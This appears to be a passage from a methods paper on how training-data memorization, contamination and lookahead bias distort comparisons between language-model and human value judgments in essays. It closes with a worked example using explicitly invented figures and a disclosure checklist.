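Suppose that after training that includes a batch of essays, a model's average log-probability per token rises from −2.60 to −2.45 on the batch and from −2.60 to −2.52 on similar held-out essays. The model would probably have improved by 0.08 on the batch without training on it, so the effect of training on it is 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07.

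This calculation assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither, and that training on the batch had no effect before it happened. Copies of an essay elsewhere in the data could violate the first assumption if the model trains on them during the comparison. The method gives an average for a batch, so it can't show whether the model memorized a particular essay.

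Lesci and colleagues measured memorization in the Pythia models using about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. The smallest model showed no lasting memorization, and larger models showed more. By the end of the first pass through the data, memorization of many batches was undetectable, and it was strongest for the most recent ones. They also point out that a test for copied passages assumes the model couldn't have produced the passage without training on it, which is doubtful for a short or predictable passage.

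The method requires saved copies of the model, a record of the order of the training data, and a held-out set, all of which are available for Pythia. Hubble allows a more direct comparison because Wei and colleagues released pairs of models that differ only in whether their training included randomly chosen extra texts. A researcher could give both models in a pair the opening of an inserted book passage and compare the value scores of what they write. The largest Hubble models have 8 billion parameters, so the result might not hold for a leading commercial model. Outsiders can't make either comparison with closed models.

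The timing of exposure also matters. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model hadn't memorized them. A text can therefore be in the training data without affecting what the finished model writes.

### Models that already know the outcome

Economists have a closely related problem, which they call lookahead bias, when they test whether a language model can predict events from text. A model that predicts a share price from a 2019 company announcement may be recalling what happened.

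Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to predict from short descriptions whether 10,000 bills in the US Congress had passed the House and the Senate. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. These rates are weak evidence of recall, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so always answering "no" would have been right slightly more often. There is better evidence in a second test, in which GPT-4o completed 344 of the descriptions exactly when given the first half of each, though some of those may have been formulaic enough to guess.

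Telling GPT-4o to ignore anything after a bill's introduction barely helped, and it still completed 330 bill descriptions exactly. With financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. A researcher comparing values shouldn't expect a prompt to stop a model from drawing on an essay it has memorized.

Ludwig and colleagues also state a condition for when a test result can stand for a model's performance on a wider population of texts. For each text r in the population, take:

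dᵣ × (qᵣ / pᵣ − 1) × lossᵣ

dᵣ is the chance that the researcher samples the text, and lossᵣ is the model's error on it. The text is either in the training data or not, and pᵣ is the probability of its actual status. qᵣ is the same probability given that the researcher sampled the text. The no training leakage condition requires these terms to add up to zero over the population. It holds if sampling a text is independent of whether the model trained on it, since qᵣ then equals pᵣ. It can also hold if the two are related, as long as the relation has no net association with the model's errors.

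To apply this to values, let the loss be the size of the gap between the model's value score and the human one. Suppose a model trained on 30% of the opinion columns from one year, and its average gap is 0.10 for those and 0.20 for the rest. The average for the whole year is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.17. If a researcher instead samples columns from a popular archive, and the model trained on 60% of them, the average is 0.14, which makes the model look closer to columnists than it is.

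A random sample of that year's columns would, on average, give the right gap for that year, 0.17, even though the model trained on many of them. But for next year's columns, which the model can't have trained on, the gap would be 0.20 if nothing else changed. Readers therefore can't judge whether there is leakage unless the paper says which texts its claim covers.

To meet the condition, Ludwig and colleagues also recommend using documents published after an open model's release or confidential documents that were never public. Both work for value comparisons. But even when the condition is met, new essays can differ from the model's because they come from a later period or because the model was post-trained.

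Their advice on measurement also applies here. When a language model scores the texts, they recommend having people score a small sample as well and using those scores to correct the model's errors. In a value comparison, that sample should include both human and model-written texts, since the model may make different scoring errors on each.

*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also gives a rough idea of the size of lookahead bias. The study trained twelve small models whose data end in successive years from 2013 to 2024, and used them to rate 61,290 company headlines as good, bad or neutral news. When each year's headlines were rated by the model whose data ended the year before, a rating one standard deviation better was associated with a share return 0.283 percentage points higher the next day. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330, about a sixth higher.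 Knowledge of later events inflated the result, but most of the predictive power remained without it.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) detected a part of a model's investment forecasts linked to memorization before the model's training cutoff, but not after it. However, the paper's measure of memorization barely varied among the later cases, so the test had little chance of detecting such a link there.

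### Partial remedies

Many researchers can't train models or find a suitable pair, so they have to reduce the problems in simpler ways. Each of these ways can introduce its own bias.

When the training data are public, an obvious first step is to remove human texts that overlap with them. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) compares definitions of overlap and finds that the share of data flagged depends on how long a word sequence must match. Requiring only a short match removes texts that merely use common phrases, while requiring a long one misses lightly edited copies.

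Removing texts that the model trained on also changes the sample. In the earlier example, famous political essays made up a quarter of the corpus and had a gap of 0.40, so removing them would lower the average gap from 0.20 to 0.13. For the same reason, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) notes that comparing a full benchmark with its clean part shows only a correlation. Deleting only the copied passages within an essay has the same problem if they are quotations that its moral argument depends on.

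Prompting a model with only a title gives it fewer cues for recalling the original text, but its default style, and so post-training, then has more influence on the output. The model may also write about a different subject from the original, since a title like "Enough is enough" could introduce an essay on almost anything. If model text differs more from human text when the prompt is a title than when it is a long opening, reduced recall is only one possible reason.

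Another option is to reword the opening. Xiao and Cheng compared models' accuracy on original and reworded test questions, because a model that memorized a question should do better on the original wording. In models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, the accuracy gap between the two wordings was on average 18.7 percentage points larger than in a clean model. In models trained only on legitimate practice questions, the gap was 1.2 points smaller than in a clean model.

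This method needs a clean model for comparison because rewording can make questions harder. On one benchmark, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions. The method also missed models that had trained on the reworded versions. For essays, a researcher could measure how much rewording the opening reduces the similarity between a model's continuation and the rest of the essay, then subtract the reduction for a model that can't have trained on that essay.

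Reference corpora from several periods help account for value drift. If the model answers the same questions each time, its average score M is the same in every comparison, and any change in the gap comes from the human texts. If the gap is 0.24 for essays from 2005 and 0.12 for essays from 2020, the human average has risen by 0.12. But the corpora must come from similar writers on similar assignments, or a change in who was writing will look like a change in values. Older texts have also had longer to spread online, and the newest may be partly machine-written.

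### Models trained only on text before a set date

A developer can also limit the period of a model's training data instead of the period of the human texts. The models in *DatedGPT* each have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 100 billion tokens. To keep later knowledge out of post-training, Yan and colleagues built each model's post-training questions and answers from documents from that model's year. The models' average benchmark scores range from only 39.4 to 41.8, so two of them would be unusually well matched as models A and B in a difference-in-differences comparison.

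An earlier series, ChronoGPT, has a version for each year from 1999. Each version continues training from the previous one on the next year's text, according to *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025). *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that later text can still get in if a document's recorded date is wrong. To check for this, the researchers asked the models who won presidential elections. The 1999 version got the 1992 election right and all five later ones in the test wrong, as expected if it hadn't seen later text.

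Training data with a set end date can still span several periods. Yan and colleagues sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them, so a page dated 2015 may contain an essay from the 1990s. *NoLBERT* (2025) sets a start date too, training only on text from 1976 to 1995. The paper gives the example of "running a program", which meant organizing an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. A model trained on the whole century could blend values from different periods, just as it could blend these meanings.

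Models trained only on much older text would reduce the temporal mismatch in comparisons with Project Gutenberg fiction from their period, though they may have trained on that fiction. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several such models, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930 and up to 13 billion parameters.

The main drawback of all these models is that they write less well. According to *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026), the 1999 version of ChronoGPT was trained on only 7 billion tokens. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test used the probabilities they gave to possible answers, but commercial models did better when the test required written answers. A value comparison needs written text, so part of any gap between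 a dated model and human authors may come from the model's weak writing.

Fine-tuning a modern model on old texts is cheaper but less reliable. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) reports that human readers could tell the output from authentic period text, though an automated judge could not. A fine-tuned model may write in a convincing period style but keep present-day assumptions, and a study of values tries to measure such assumptions.

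### An example with 400 essays

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether chatbot B writes more progressive school essays than American students of its own time. Each essay gets a score from −1 (traditional) to +1 (progressive). B has a stated cutoff of June 2025 and was released that October. Model A, an older version of the same size, has a cutoff of June 2023. The researcher has four groups of 100 essays, all answering the same ten questions. All the figures are invented.

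| Student essays | Possible exposure | Students' average score | Gap (B minus students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted online in 2021 | A and B | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Posted online in 2024 | B only | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Posted online in early 2026 | Neither | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Written in class in early 2026, never posted | Neither | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Model B receives only the questions and writes 40 essays on each, which score 0.28 on average. The researcher first checks the dates by searching for earlier versions of each posted essay and testing both models' knowledge of recent events. Neither check finds a problem.

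The next check, for exposure, has both models continue the 2024 essays and the class essays from their first 50 words. The average distance from the student's score is 0.40 for A and 0.34 for B on the 2024 essays, and 0.39 for A and 0.37 for B on the class essays. The estimated effect of exposure is the difference between B's advantages on the two sets, 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, which includes any effect of knowing about events. If B's advantage varies between essays with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.15 × √(2/100) = 0.021, and the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.08.

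Those 50-word openings are a stronger cue than a question alone, so 0.04, the best estimate of how far exposure may have shrunk the gap for the 2021 essays, probably errs on the high side. The class essays don't need this correction.

The students' average rose from 0.04 in 2021 to 0.10 in the 2026 class essays. Part of that rise may be due to which students post their essays. B's training text covers many years, so the researcher calculates the gap for both dates. The gap is 0.18 for 2026 and 0.24 for 2021. Adding 0.04 for exposure raises the 2021 gap to 0.28. The essays posted in 2026 may be partly machine-written, which could explain why they are closest to B's. The researcher decided in advance to report these posted essays separately and leave them out of the range.

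To estimate the effect of post-training, the researcher gives B's base version the same questions, written as essay headings. Its essays average 0.20, so post-training accounts for about 0.08 of the finished model's score. The researcher reports this effect separately and doesn't subtract it from the score, because the study is about the chatbot students use.

The last check uses a second scoring model from a different company. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that different companies' models ranked the same texts with an average correlation of only 0.52, and that differences between the texts explained only about a third of the variation in scores. In this example, the second scorer gives a gap of 0.15 for the class essays and 0.20 for those from 2021. Human coders also score 30 student essays and 30 of B's, and their scores show no clear error in either direction.

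The researcher reports that B's essays are more progressive than the students' by 0.15 to 0.28. With 100 essays in each group and a standard deviation of 0.4, sampling error widens this range by about 0.08 at each end. The lowest estimate is then 0.07, which is still above zero, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

Readers can check a range like this only if they know the dates and tests behind it. The date of generation matters even when the product's name stays the same, since Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4o's answers to identical prompts changed from month to month without any announcement. A paper should disclose:

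- when people wrote the human texts, and when any version of each first became public
- each generator's exact version, stated cutoff and release date, any estimate of its effective cutoff for the source, and the date of generation
- the full prompts, including how much of each human text they contain
- every test for exposure, including those that found nothing, and all four averages behind a difference-in-differences estimate
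- which texts the researcher removed and why, with results before and after
- the average human score for each period, and any checks for machine-written text
- the base version's results, or a statement that no base version was available
- the version and cutoff of each scoring model, and how well the scorers agreed with each other and with human coders
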